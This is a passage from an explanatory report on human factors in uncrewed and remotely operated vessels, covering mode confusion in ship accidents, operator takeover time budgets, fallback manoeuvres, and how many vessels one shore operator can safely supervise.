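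The Manawanui case is simpler than the other two because no mode changed by itself, and the mode involved, autopilot, is one of the most familiar on any ship. The navy's chief, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said that whoever was in control should have checked the panel that showed whether the autopilot was on.

Like the McCain's crew, the crew of the Manawanui mistook a mode problem for a mechanical failure. Controls that are inactive in the current mode feel much the same as broken ones. Someone who suspects a broken thruster will look for the fault or a backup, and may lose the few minutes when pressing one button would have solved the problem.

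### The California drone boats

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two mishaps during US Navy tests of uncrewed boats off California. In July, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. One was made by Saronic and the other by BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water.

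A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the causes were software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The account doesn't establish what mode any of the boats was in or what the operators believed.

The towing accident looks more like mode confusion than the collision does. People don't normally tow a boat unless they believe its engine will stay idle, but some command or fault evidently made this one accelerate. If two layers of software could both command the engine, the operators needed to know which one was in control, just as the McCain's crew needed to know which station was in control. But a software fault could also have caused the accident even if everyone was right about the mode. The collision may have been a failure to detect a stationary boat, which isn't a mode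 problem.

### From crewed ships to uncrewed ones

The Royal Majesty, the John S. McCain and the Manawanui all had full crews. The California boats were uncrewed, but they provide the weakest evidence of mode confusion. The argument that mode confusion will affect uncrewed vessels therefore rests mostly on how it arises, rather than on these incidents.

Mode confusion can affect operators ashore as well as those aboard, because both control and monitor the vessel through an interface. The McCain's helmsman turned a wheel that sent orders through an electronic control system, and the Royal Majesty's officers watched a map on a screen.

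Recovering from mode confusion will probably be harder from shore. Lookouts on the Royal Majesty saw lights that contradicted the map, although the second officer ignored them, and the people on the McCain's bridge could see the tanker out of the window. An operator ashore might have only the misleading display. An uncrewed vessel also needs automatic responses to a lost link, as the invented survey boat did, and each response changes the mode when the operator is least able to see the change.

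One possible advantage of a shore centre is that a designer can put all the information about modes on one workstation, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers had to walk to the chart room for it. But the centres Man and Persson visited have many screens and may not do this.

### Training or design

Several investigators have explained these accidents mainly by what the crews did not know. The US Navy found that nobody on the McCain's bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the ship control console when steering fails. Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision* reports that the Singapore investigators thought the crew probably lacked the necessary knowledge of the steering system. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) summarises the probable cause in its title and lists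 backup manual mode only as a contributing factor. The New Zealand inquiry attributed the loss of the Manawanui to a series of human errors.

Considerable evidence supports this explanation. The McCain's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and some of its sailors were on temporary assignment from a ship with a different steering system. The NTSB also found that the watchstanders, particularly the one at the lee helm, were acutely fatigued, a problem that neither training nor design would have fixed.

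But the NTSB also concluded that the design made the errors that led to the collision more likely. Task & Purpose quotes its conclusion that transferring the throttles separately was "unnecessarily complex", and that the touch screen gave the sailor no way to feel that the throttles were mismatched. For the Royal Majesty, the NTSB listed design deficiencies in the probable cause, alongside training and the officers' overreliance on automation.

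One way to compare the explanations is to change one thing at a time.

| Accident | Could better training or procedures alone have prevented it? | Could a different design alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Probably, if the officers had compared the GPS with the Loran-C | Probably, if the autopilot had checked whether the GPS data were valid |
| John S. McCain | Probably, if the crew had pressed the override button | Probably, if taking the steering had always required permission |
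| Manawanui | Probably, if the crew had checked the autopilot panel | Possibly, with a warning that the autopilot was ignoring their commands |
| California towing accident | Unknown | Unknown |

Training and design probably both contributed to the Royal Majesty and McCain accidents, so calling either one a training failure doesn't show that the design was sound. The training explanation fits the Manawanui accident best, because the mode was familiar and a panel displayed it.

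Where either training or a design change would have worked, the design change is generally more dependable, because training has to work for every operator, even on a bad night and in a situation they may never have met. The Royal Majesty's second officer had been with the company for less than six weeks. The experienced pilots Sarter and Woods studied still mishandled the aborted take-off, although those with more experience were better at choosing between modes. A safeguard against accidental transfers would have protected the McCain's crew without further training.

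Design changes have drawbacks too. Backup manual mode let any station take over steering immediately, which is useful if the station in control really has failed. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. Captains will follow that advice willingly only if those modes are reliable, and more than 60 fault reports had given the McCain's captain reason to doubt that they were.

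Training also depends on somebody knowing that a mode exists and how it affects the rest of the system. The Royal Majesty's officers knew what "DR" meant on the receiver's screen. But according to STN Atlas, nobody told the company during the ship's construction that the receiver would fall back to dead reckoning, so its engineers could hardly have warned the officers how their autopilot would respond.

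## Taking control of a vessel in a degraded mode

An operator who knows which mode a vessel is in can still take control too late. This is most likely in a degraded mode, when part of the vessel's sensing, computing, propulsion or communication has failed or become unreliable. Such faults are also a common reason for the automation to alert the operator, so operators will often take over a vessel that isn't working properly. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* found that unsafe operator actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, based on a map of how ships are controlled rather than on accident counts.

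### The steps of a handover

After a fault, eight things have to happen before the vessel is out of danger:

1. The system detects the fault.
2. It sends an alert ashore.
3. The operator notices the alert and turns to the right screen.
4. The operator rebuilds a picture of the situation.
5. The operator decides what to do.
6. The operator gives the command.
7. The command crosses the link.
8. The vessel responds, for example by turning clear of an obstacle.

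Together they must take less time than the fault needs to cause harm:

detection + alert + attention + picture + decision + command + link delay + response < time from fault to harm

The operator gets only part of that time. The time budget runs from the call for intervention to the last moment at which intervention can still work, so it leaves out the detection and alert at the start and the vessel's response at the end:

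time budget = time from fault to harm − (detection + alert + response)

The handover can succeed only if the remaining steps fit into what is left:

attention + picture + decision + command + link delay < time budget

At 18 knots, a typical speed for a container ship, a vessel covers about 185 metres in 20 seconds and 0.9 nautical miles in three minutes. Suppose an uncrewed ship at that speed is heading for a drifting fishing boat 1.5 nautical miles away when the ship's collision avoidance software crashes. The ship will reach the boat in 300 seconds. The table compares two versions of this emergency, with invented times in seconds. In the first, only the software fails. In the second, a power fault crashes the software and also disables the radar, the main link and one of two steering pumps.

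| Step | Software only | Power fault | Why the power fault adds time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 40 | The monitoring computer has to restart |
| Alert | 2 | 5 | The backup link is slower |
| Attention | 5 | 15 | Several alarms sound at once |
| Picture | 60 | 90 | The radar picture is missing |
| Decision | 15 | 30 | The operator has to find out what still works |
| Command | 5 | 10 | The operator has to switch to backup controls |
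| Link delay | 1 | 5 | The backup link is slower |
| Response | 90 | 120 | The rudder moves more slowly on one pump |
| **Total** | **183** | **315** | |

In the first case, the operator and the link need 86 of the 203 seconds available, so the ship clears the boat with almost two minutes to spare. In the second, they need 150 seconds but have only 135, so the ship is 15 seconds too late, even though no single step takes more than 35 seconds longer.

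The steps can overlap. An operator who orders the ship to slow down before fully understanding the problem gains time to work out the rest, provided the ship keeps enough speed to steer.

### Why a degraded mode slows every step

Often the operator would have used the failed equipment to understand the failure. Salt on a camera lens, for example, obscures the image for both the software and the operator. Schipper and Hijdra (2025) describe a similar problem in inland shipping in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study by the Dutch institute MARIN for the national waterways authority. A skipper on board can feel the hull vibrate in shallow water, but an operator ashore can't, and at night the operator can't see the stern wave or the falling water at the banks either. The operator then depends on the echo sounder, and if it fails, the first sign of trouble may be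 a rudder that responds poorly. Schipper and Hijdra recommend ending remote operation if the echo sounder fails in the dark.

A weak link delays both what the operator sees and the commands the operator sends. If signals take two seconds each way, a ship at 18 knots moves about 37 metres between sending an image and receiving a response, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the link fails completely, Schipper and Hijdra expect the vessel to carry on under power, probably still turning, with nobody in control. They suggest using three independent data channels and ending remote operation when only one is left.

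Several alarms may also share one cause. The power fault in the example would set off alarms for the software, the radar, the link and the steering pump, and an operator who treats them as four separate problems could use up the whole time budget on the wrong one. Operators can also make the opposite mistake, as the pipeline controllers in Edmonton did when they settled on a single, incorrect explanation for all their alarms.

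### Faults that automation hides

Automation can delay the detection of a fault by compensating for it. For example, a vessel might be holding position in a steady wind that pushes it with a force of 6 kilonewtons. At full power its thrusters can push back with 10, so the software runs them at 60 per cent. If a thruster then begins to fail and the available force drops by 0.1 kilonewtons a minute, the software turns the thrusters up. They reach 80 per cent after 25 minutes and 100 per cent after 40, and the vessel holds its position throughout. It then starts to drift, and an operator who takes over cannot hold it in position either, because the thrusters no longer produce enough force.

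A position alarm would sound only after the vessel had begun to drift. An alarm set to sound when the thrusters reached 80 per cent would give 15 minutes' warning. It couldn't distinguish a failing thruster from a rising wind, but either would justify calling the operator. The autopilot of the Boeing 747SP similarly masked the loss of engine power by compensating for it.

A fault can also give plenty of warning that is easy to dismiss. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes what happened on the cruise ship Viking Sky, based largely on an interim investigation report. On the morning of 23 March 2019, off Norway, the ship's diesel generators, which also powered its propulsion, set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Each alarm cleared within seconds of the crew acknowledging it.

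That afternoon the ship reached an exposed stretch of coast in winds of about 50 knots. At 13:45 one generator shut itself down, and another followed eight seconds later. The crew restarted the second, but by 13:58 the ship had lost all power and was drifting towards reefs with 1,373 people aboard. The crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting. At its closest, it was about a ship's length from grounding. The engineers restarted the generators after about half an hour.

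Porathe thinks the generators probably had too little oil, which sloshed about in the waves, and that this caused nearly all the alarms. The engines shut down automatically to prevent damage, and the crew had no say in where the ship stopped, although sheltered water was only half an hour away. He argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown. That seems right for a ship about to hit a reef, although running the engines without enough oil might have wrecked them, and the crew needed them to get away. On an uncrewed ship, an operator would have had to restart the engines from ashore, if that was possible.

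### How long people take

Researchers have timed people taking control in several settings, but they have not all timed the same thing.

Most of the data comes from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about drivers who have to resume control when an automated car reaches its limits. In the terms used here for vessels, these transitions are handovers, because the car starts them. The paper defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

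A driver's first input does not show that they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues also report that drivers who have very little time respond faster but perform worse, so a driver can take over within the time allowed and still do it badly. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, gives separate times for the stages of a takeover, measured in a simulator with 60 people after a highly distracting drive. Ninety per cent had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, but it took 7 to 8 seconds for the same share to switch off the automation.

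The closest maritime measurement of takeover time comes from the first experimental results on highly automated inland vessels, published by Shyshova and colleagues (2024). Christensen and colleagues conclude from them that a takeover may last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch and colleagues gave operators either 20 or 60 seconds to intervene, so the shorter window left them little or no margin by this standard.

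Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they need when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. They estimated that in an emergency it would take them an average of 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes. Experience made no difference to their estimates.

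A small group of people made these estimates from memory, and the estimates include the walk to the bridge. An operator already at the console should be faster, but a captain who reaches the bridge can look out of the windows, feel the deck move and ask an officer what has happened.

| Source | What the time covers | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | From a car's request to the first conscious steering or braking | 2.72 seconds on average | 520 cases from earlier studies |
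| UDV | Returning from distraction to switching off a car's automation | 7–8 seconds for 90 per cent of drivers | Simulator test of 60 people |
| Shyshova and colleagues | Taking over a highly automated inland vessel | Over 20 seconds | First experiments, simplified scenarios |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Walking to the bridge and understanding an emergency | 2.9 minutes on average | Estimates by 47 captains |
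| Schipper and Hijdra | Reaching an unattended wheelhouse and gaining control after a lost link | At least 3 minutes | Assumption |

For an ROC, 20 seconds is probably a minimum for an operator who is already at the console and following the vessel. Three minutes is a reasonable guess for one who has been away from the desk or busy with something else. Porathe asks whether designers should plan for "six seconds or six minutes". He answers that it depends on the situation and on how far out of the loop the operator is, but that an operator who has been working on another vessel is more likely to need minutes.

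Liang and colleagues note that takeover times have a long tail, so a time budget based on the average will be too short for a substantial number of drivers. The same problem applies to the captains, who reported that in their most stressful emergencies they had 8.1 minutes on average before it would have been too late. That is ample for the average captain but not for one who needs 10 minutes.

### Helping the operator catch up

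Of the 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer had handed over effectively, but only 18 said the bridge's alarms and messages were effective. Eleven called the alarms ineffective. An uncrewed vessel has no officer to explain the problem, so the operator has to understand it from the screen.

Porathe has sketched a display for this purpose. It would replace the usual mass of readings with the few things an operator needs first:

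- what is happening, shown as a simple picture of the encounter
- how much time remains before the vessel acts by itself
- the weather, light and visibility around the vessel
- how the automation interprets the situation and what it plans to do
- other possible actions, which the operator can choose with one click

The countdown could be especially useful because it would tell an operator immediately how urgent the call is. The captains took about three minutes whether the call was their most recent or their most stressful. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the captains hurried to the bridge each time and learned how urgent the call was only when they arrived.

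The display is a concept, and Porathe doesn't report a test of it. Its main weakness is that its summary depends on the automation's assessment of the situation, which may be wrong in a degraded mode. A clear but wrong summary could be worse than none, so the display should at least show which sensors have failed.

Christensen and colleagues interviewed the people who took control in five harbour trials. These operators wanted to see at all times who was in control, and they preferred short messages to dense text. They also wanted hazards marked on the camera picture because they kept having to look back and forth between the camera and the map. Their answers suggest improvements, but five trials of a single scenario can't show that these would save time.

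Porathe also proposes operator readiness levels. A shift would mix periods when an operator must respond quickly, such as during a port entry, with periods when a slower response is acceptable. The vessel would track the current level and alert the operator early enough to allow for the expected response time. This is more realistic than assuming that operators are always ready.

Planned changes of control are much easier. For inland vessels, Schipper and Hijdra recommend a straight stretch of water without traffic, bridges or locks, with the engines idling, the rudder near the middle and an extra lookout. In data from one company's planned changeovers, they found no sign of an emergency in the three minutes before or after each one. That is good evidence for the procedure, but a vessel can also fail on a bend or in traffic.

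### Calling earlier or letting the vessel act

If the time budget is too short, the vessel can call the operator earlier. At 18 knots, calling 3 miles from an obstacle instead of 1.5 gives the operator five more minutes. But calling earlier also produces more unnecessary calls. Suppose a ship has 20 encounters a week that look difficult at 3 miles, and its software resolves 18 of them before 1.5 miles. Calling at 3 miles would produce 20 calls a week, compared with two at 1.5 miles. Operators learn from the extra calls to expect false alarms, and someone supervising several vessels may get more than one call at once.

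Liang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in cars. Drivers do better when they have more time than they need, but the benefit disappears if the request to take over comes much too early, and some may dismiss it as a false alarm. In the studies the team compared, the recommended time budget left drivers an average of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. "Too early" probably means something different at sea. The captains had 8 to 10 minutes on average, and Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called some of them too late to avoid a collision comfortably.

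The vessel can call its operator early only about problems it can predict, such as fog, a busy strait or a thruster that is slowly losing power. It cannot do this when software crashes without warning.

Alternatively, the vessel can enter a fallback state by itself and call the operator at the same time. This can postpone the harm, though it doesn't make the operator any faster. Once the ship in the example has slowed from 18 knots to 6, it takes 15 minutes instead of five to cover 1.5 miles. Porathe writes that the automation should never give up control of the ship to an unprepared operator.

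Schipper and Hijdra take the same position on inland vessels. Many of these vessels have a track pilot, which keeps them on a preset line along the river. Schipper and Hijdra don't accept it as a fallback, because it can't detect or avoid other vessels or bridges. Unless a vessel can keep itself safe for at least three minutes after losing its link, they want a competent person in the wheelhouse throughout. An uncrewed vessel has no one in the wheelhouse, so by their reasoning it needs a fallback that can keep it safe for at least that long.

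The vessel therefore has to act first when a fault is sudden. If a fault develops gradually, it is better to call the operator early, while the equipment still works and all the options are available.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it is often the wrong one. Christensen and colleagues also showed their 40 harbour scenes to people and asked which of several manoeuvres they would accept. A majority accepted holding position in only 45 per cent of the scenes. The researchers had chosen difficult scenes, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, but a fallback has to work in difficult situations.

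Their AI model chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68 per cent of the scenes. That looks better, though with 40 scenes the true difference could be small. In simulations of the ten scenes that showed a fire, its choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire in a minute at 1 knot. In the worst case, the vessel ended up about a metre closer. During the live trials, the model took about 30 seconds to choose. Newer models may be faster, but a vessel that has to wait for a decision still needs a simple, safe action to take in the meantime.

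Every fallback depends on its surroundings and on equipment that may itself have failed.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Working thrusters and a reliable position | In a channel with ships behind, or in wind stronger than the remaining thrust |
| Stop the engine and drift | Open water downwind | Near a shore, or in high waves |
| Anchor | Shallow water and a seabed that holds the anchor | In deep water or a storm |
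| Continue slowly | Sensors that still detect traffic | After the radar and cameras have failed |

In a narrow channel, a ship that slows too much may lose its steering, because a rudder works only while water flows past it. The current can then push the ship aground or across the path of others. A ship following half a mile behind at 12 knots would reach it in two and a half minutes, and may not be able to stop or turn in time. In heavy weather, a ship without propulsion can turn side-on to the waves and roll violently. The automatic shutdown on the Viking Sky protected its engines but put the ship in far more danger.

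*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers. That study simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the study's assumptions, braking this way could be unsafe because of the traffic behind.

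They also identify a gap in the usual arrangement, in which a remote driver takes over when an automated car's software can't handle a situation, such as roadworks. If the link fails while the remote driver is steering the car through, the driver can't control it, and the software is in a situation it was never designed for. The same could happen to a vessel whose software can't enter a lock. If the link drops while the operator is steering the vessel in with the joystick, nothing can control it safely between the lock walls.

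Their solution is to allow remote driving only where the vehicle could reach a condition of acceptable risk by itself. Designers would no longer have to prove that the link will never fail, which is nearly impossible. This seems a sound rule for uncrewed vessels too, but it could rule out remote control in some of the places where the operator is most useful, unless builders give the vessel a separate system that can bring it to safety there.

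### Four emergencies on one ferry

Real emergencies can combine several of these problems. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, staged one such emergency for RISE, Sweden's state research institute. They used the MF Estelle, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers along a 700-metre canal route in Stockholm. It normally has one operator aboard, but they treated it as uncrewed for the exercise. The ferry had no ROC, so they covered its bridge windows and had the operator work with camera images, a chart with laser sensor data and the thruster controls. Three researchers played passengers, and members of the Stockholm Fire Department played the rescuers.

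First, a dummy fell overboard. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby while a passenger threw a lifebuoy and divers came to recover the dummy. Next, during a simulated battery fire, the operator guided the passengers onto a rescue boat. Then the ROC lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object until the operator anchored it remotely. Firefighters towed the ferry and tried to steer it to the dock.

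The operator felt calmer than during safety drills on board, and thought this helped him make decisions. But he warned that the distance could make an emergency feel like a video game. His main difficulty was communication, because he had to monitor the ferry while dealing with the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, which he described as "too many external links". Each conversation takes attention away from the handover steps of rebuilding situation awareness and making decisions.

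The firefighters estimated they would need about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or up to 45 if they were busy. That may be too long for someone in the water, so the vessel, the operator and the passengers have to keep the person alive until help comes. The firefighters wanted the ferry to stay close, keep the person in sight and release lifebuoys as early as possible.

The firefighters' arrival also created another handover, from the ROC to people who didn't know the vessel. Firefighters usually rely on the crew for that knowledge. "We are not mariners to a 100 percent," one of them said, adding that not everyone would be comfortable using an unfamiliar computer screen, even with instructions. The ferry looks much the same at both ends, so even "port" and "starboard" could cause confusion. The firefighters asked for clearly marked controls aboard for critical actions, ideally the same few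 buttons on every autonomous ferry.

The exercise was qualitative and involved one operator on a calm autumn day. The published account does not include the operator's reaction times, so the exercise shows which tasks compete for an operator's attention but not how long a handover takes. The operator could also feel the ferry move, which an operator ashore could not.

Several assumptions made the job easier than it would be in practice. The operator had an accurate passenger count, and the remote fire suppression put out the fire before the firefighters arrived, although operators can't yet activate the real ferry's system remotely. The operator could also drop the anchor after losing control of the ferry. If the link had failed completely, the anchor command would not have reached the ferry, which would have kept drifting unless it could anchor itself or someone aboard knew how to anchor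 it.

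## How many vessels one operator can supervise

The operator in the Stockholm exercise supervised only one small ferry and still found there were too many demands. Owners nevertheless hope that one person will eventually supervise several vessels, since an operator who mostly watches has time to spare. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe this idle time as something an organisation can use to run more vehicles with the same staff. How many more depends on how often each vessel needs help, how long the help takes, and whether several vessels need it at the same time. This last factor is much harder to estimate.

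### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich based it on two quantities in 2003. Neglect time is how long a vessel can run acceptably without attention from the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it to restore acceptable performance. The estimate is then:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

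Suppose a vessel can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it runs, the operator has time to deal with five others, so the fan-out is six.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood used a slightly different version, dividing activity time (how long a robot keeps making useful progress after a command) by interaction time. The two versions give the same answer if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. A car has a fan-out of one, the lower limit, because the driver has to steer for as long as the car is moving, so activity time and interaction time are almost equal.

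Olsen and Wood changed the formula because neglect time proved hard to measure. They had placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each ran before it got stuck, but the resulting times were too high. Videos showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave only short commands because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator. Someone who distrusts Seahawk's collision avoidance will watch every crossing from start to finish, however well the software performed in its trials.

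Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps probably take longer as the number of robots grows, so a sixth vessel would add more work than a second.

Researchers measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep busy, by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average. They could do this because the robots were searching for targets, and an idle robot only slows the search down. An idle vessel in a shipping lane is a danger to others, so an operator may be able to keep more vessels busy than they can keep safe.

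The estimate of six also leaves the operator no spare time, because six vessels at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below 70 per cent would reduce the estimate to four vessels.

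### Time lost to waiting

The basic formula also assumes that vessels ask for help one at a time, that the operator responds at once, and that the operator always attends to the right vessel. Cummings and Mitchell dropped these assumptions and counted three kinds of waiting:

- A vessel waits while the operator works out what to do about it. They count this as part of interaction time.
- It waits in a queue while the operator deals with another vessel.
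- It waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

The last two go into the formula as extra time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each vessel in the earlier example spends a minute unnoticed and a minute in the queue before each 2-minute interaction, the result is 10 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.5. The operator can then supervise three vessels instead of six, even though the vessels and the work each one needs are the same.

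Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with simulated aircraft. Twelve people, nine of them with some flying experience, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences. They did one session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Each person used one of four planning displays. The simplest was a table of text. With the most automated one, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

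Needs that operators failed to notice caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for decisions and 35 seconds in the queue. In the busier session, including the waiting times cut the estimated fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, with the smallest cut for the most automated display. Automation had removed much of the operators' work with that display, but they still failed to notice some of what remained.

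One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to spread the work. People who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Designers of a shore centre could easily repeat this mistake, because a tool that helps operators plan their workload also gives them another display to monitor.

The figure of 264 seconds may be too high, because the researchers counted a need as unnoticed whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, even though the operator might have seen the problem and been thinking about it. The comparison between displays is also weak, with only three people per display. The finding that unnoticed needs accounted for most of the waiting time is firmer, since their share was 63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

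Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula to set an upper limit, not to predict how many vehicles a person could control. The result can never fall below one, however long the waits become, so the formula can't show that a single vessel is too many for an operator who has other work to do. It also treats waiting time as fixed, but each extra vessel makes the queue longer for all the others.

### When calls come at random

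Queueing theory can estimate how quickly the waits grow. In the simplest model, one operator deals with one call at a time, in the order they arrive. Calls come independently and at random. The time each one takes varies in the pattern mathematicians call exponential, with many short calls and a few long ones. The average wait before the operator starts on a call is then:

average wait = average length of a call × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

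Suppose each vessel calls the operator every 30 minutes on average and each call takes 4 minutes. Three vessels keep the operator busy 40 per cent of the time, and the average wait for an answer is about 2.7 minutes (4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6). Six vessels double the operator's busy time to 80 per cent, but the average wait rises sixfold, to 16 minutes.

This model is too pessimistic for a small fleet because it assumes that vessels keep making new calls at the same rate while waiting. The last column of the table instead assumes that a vessel makes no further calls until the operator has dealt with it, and then runs for another 30 minutes on average before calling again.

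| Vessels | Busy share in the simple model | Average wait in the simple model | Average wait if waiting vessels make no new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 1.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| 4 | 53% | 4.6 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 8.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 6 | 80% | 16.0 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 7 | 93% | 56.0 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

The fallback state largely determines which column is more realistic. The last column is closer for a vessel that stops safely and waits. A vessel that carries on through traffic with an unsolved problem may produce several more alarms before anybody answers the first, so the simple model is closer.

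Even the shorter estimated waits can be too long. In the earlier example of a ship whose collision avoidance software crashed 1.5 miles from a fishing boat, the operator had 203 seconds and needed 86, which left 117 to spare. With six vessels, the average wait in the more favourable model is 216 seconds, so all 203 seconds would pass before the operator looked at the ship. With three vessels, the average wait is about a minute, and the operator would usually be in time. In the simple model, about 30 per cent of calls would wait longer than 117 seconds with three vessels, and 73 per cent with six.

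Nehme and Cummings point out that an operator could interrupt a routine call to answer an urgent one. That would help the ship near the fishing boat, if the operator could tell from the alarm that its call was urgent. But switching takes time, because the operator has to recall what the other vessel was doing, and the routine call still needs an answer later.

The basic fan-out formula gives a limit of seven vessels here, because seven 4-minute calls fit into 30 minutes. That limit is correct only if the calls never overlap.

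### When every vessel calls at once

Both queueing models assume that one vessel's problems are independent of another's. Research on fan-out often starts from a similar assumption. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, state that their robots perform independent tasks. This is a reasonable starting point, but vessels in the same waters share the weather, and vessels anywhere may share satellites, software and a shore centre.

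A storm can push a whole fleet towards the edge of its operational envelope within an hour. Interference with satellite navigation can leave every vessel in an area without a reliable position. A link outage is worse in one respect, because the operator can't respond to any of the vessels. According to Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, the MUNIN project planned to have a ship stop if it lost its link. If a centre lost its connection to six ships, all six would stop, and the operator would have to check them all when the connection came back.

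Vessels are far more likely to have emergencies at the same time when those emergencies share a cause. Suppose each of three vessels needs urgent help 1 per cent of the time. If their problems are independent, all three will need help at once for an average of about 32 seconds a year. A single storm that leaves all three needing urgent help for an hour increases that year's total more than 100 times.

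Suppose six vessels need help at the same moment, each needs exactly 4 minutes of the operator's work, and each will be in serious trouble after 10 minutes. The operator finishes with the first vessel at minute 4 and the second at minute 8, but wouldn't finish with the third until minute 12, so the operator saves only two of the six. With three vessels, the operator would still save two, leaving one without help in time instead of four. Adding vessels doesn't increase the number the operator can rescue, so each extra vessel has to depend on its own fallback.

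Four minutes is probably optimistic, too, because handovers take longer in a degraded mode.

The average wait would hardly show any of this. Six vessels that each call every 30 minutes make 8,640 calls in 30 days. If all six call at once on a single occasion and wait 10 minutes each on average, the month's average wait rises by less than half a second. A company that judged its centre by that average would see almost no sign of a near-disaster.

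### One ferry or three

These calculations show what follows from particular assumptions, not how well people actually do. The most informative maritime experiment comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ferries from a shore control room. They varied five things:

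- whether the operator was a navigator or a gamer
- whether the operator monitored for 5 or 30 minutes before the emergency
- whether the operator supervised one vessel or three
- whether the operator had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene
- whether a decision support system was available

Each person dealt with a handover first and then a takeover, so practice may have made the takeover easier. People performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Navigators and gamers did about equally well. The longer monitoring period affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

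*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about collisions in the same experiment. The ferry was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The virtual ferry was crossing at 3 knots when it stopped automatically to let a boat pass. This left it in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the operator took control. In some trials the operator saw an on-screen request to take over.

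| Time available | What the operator supervised | Message on screen | Operators who took over in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One ferry, light traffic | Yes | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One ferry, light traffic | No | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries, heavy traffic | Yes | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries, heavy traffic | No | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Either | Either | 100% |

Everyone took over in time when they had 60 seconds, even with three ferries and no message. When they had only 20 seconds, nobody supervising three ferries without a message managed it. The number of vessels mattered when time was short, so a safe limit for one operator depends on how little time the most urgent takeover is likely to allow, and no single number can apply to all waters.

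The percentages are rough because the researchers spread 32 people over many combinations, so each figure is based on only a handful of trials. Cheng and colleagues also calculated how likely differences this large would be if a factor had no effect on takeover time. The probability was below 0.01 per cent for available time, 0.7 per cent for the message and 3.5 per cent for the number of ferries. The evidence for the number of ferries is the weakest of the three, though it still passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. The probabilities for monitoring time and experience were 16 and 99 per cent, so there is no good reason to think that either affected takeover time.

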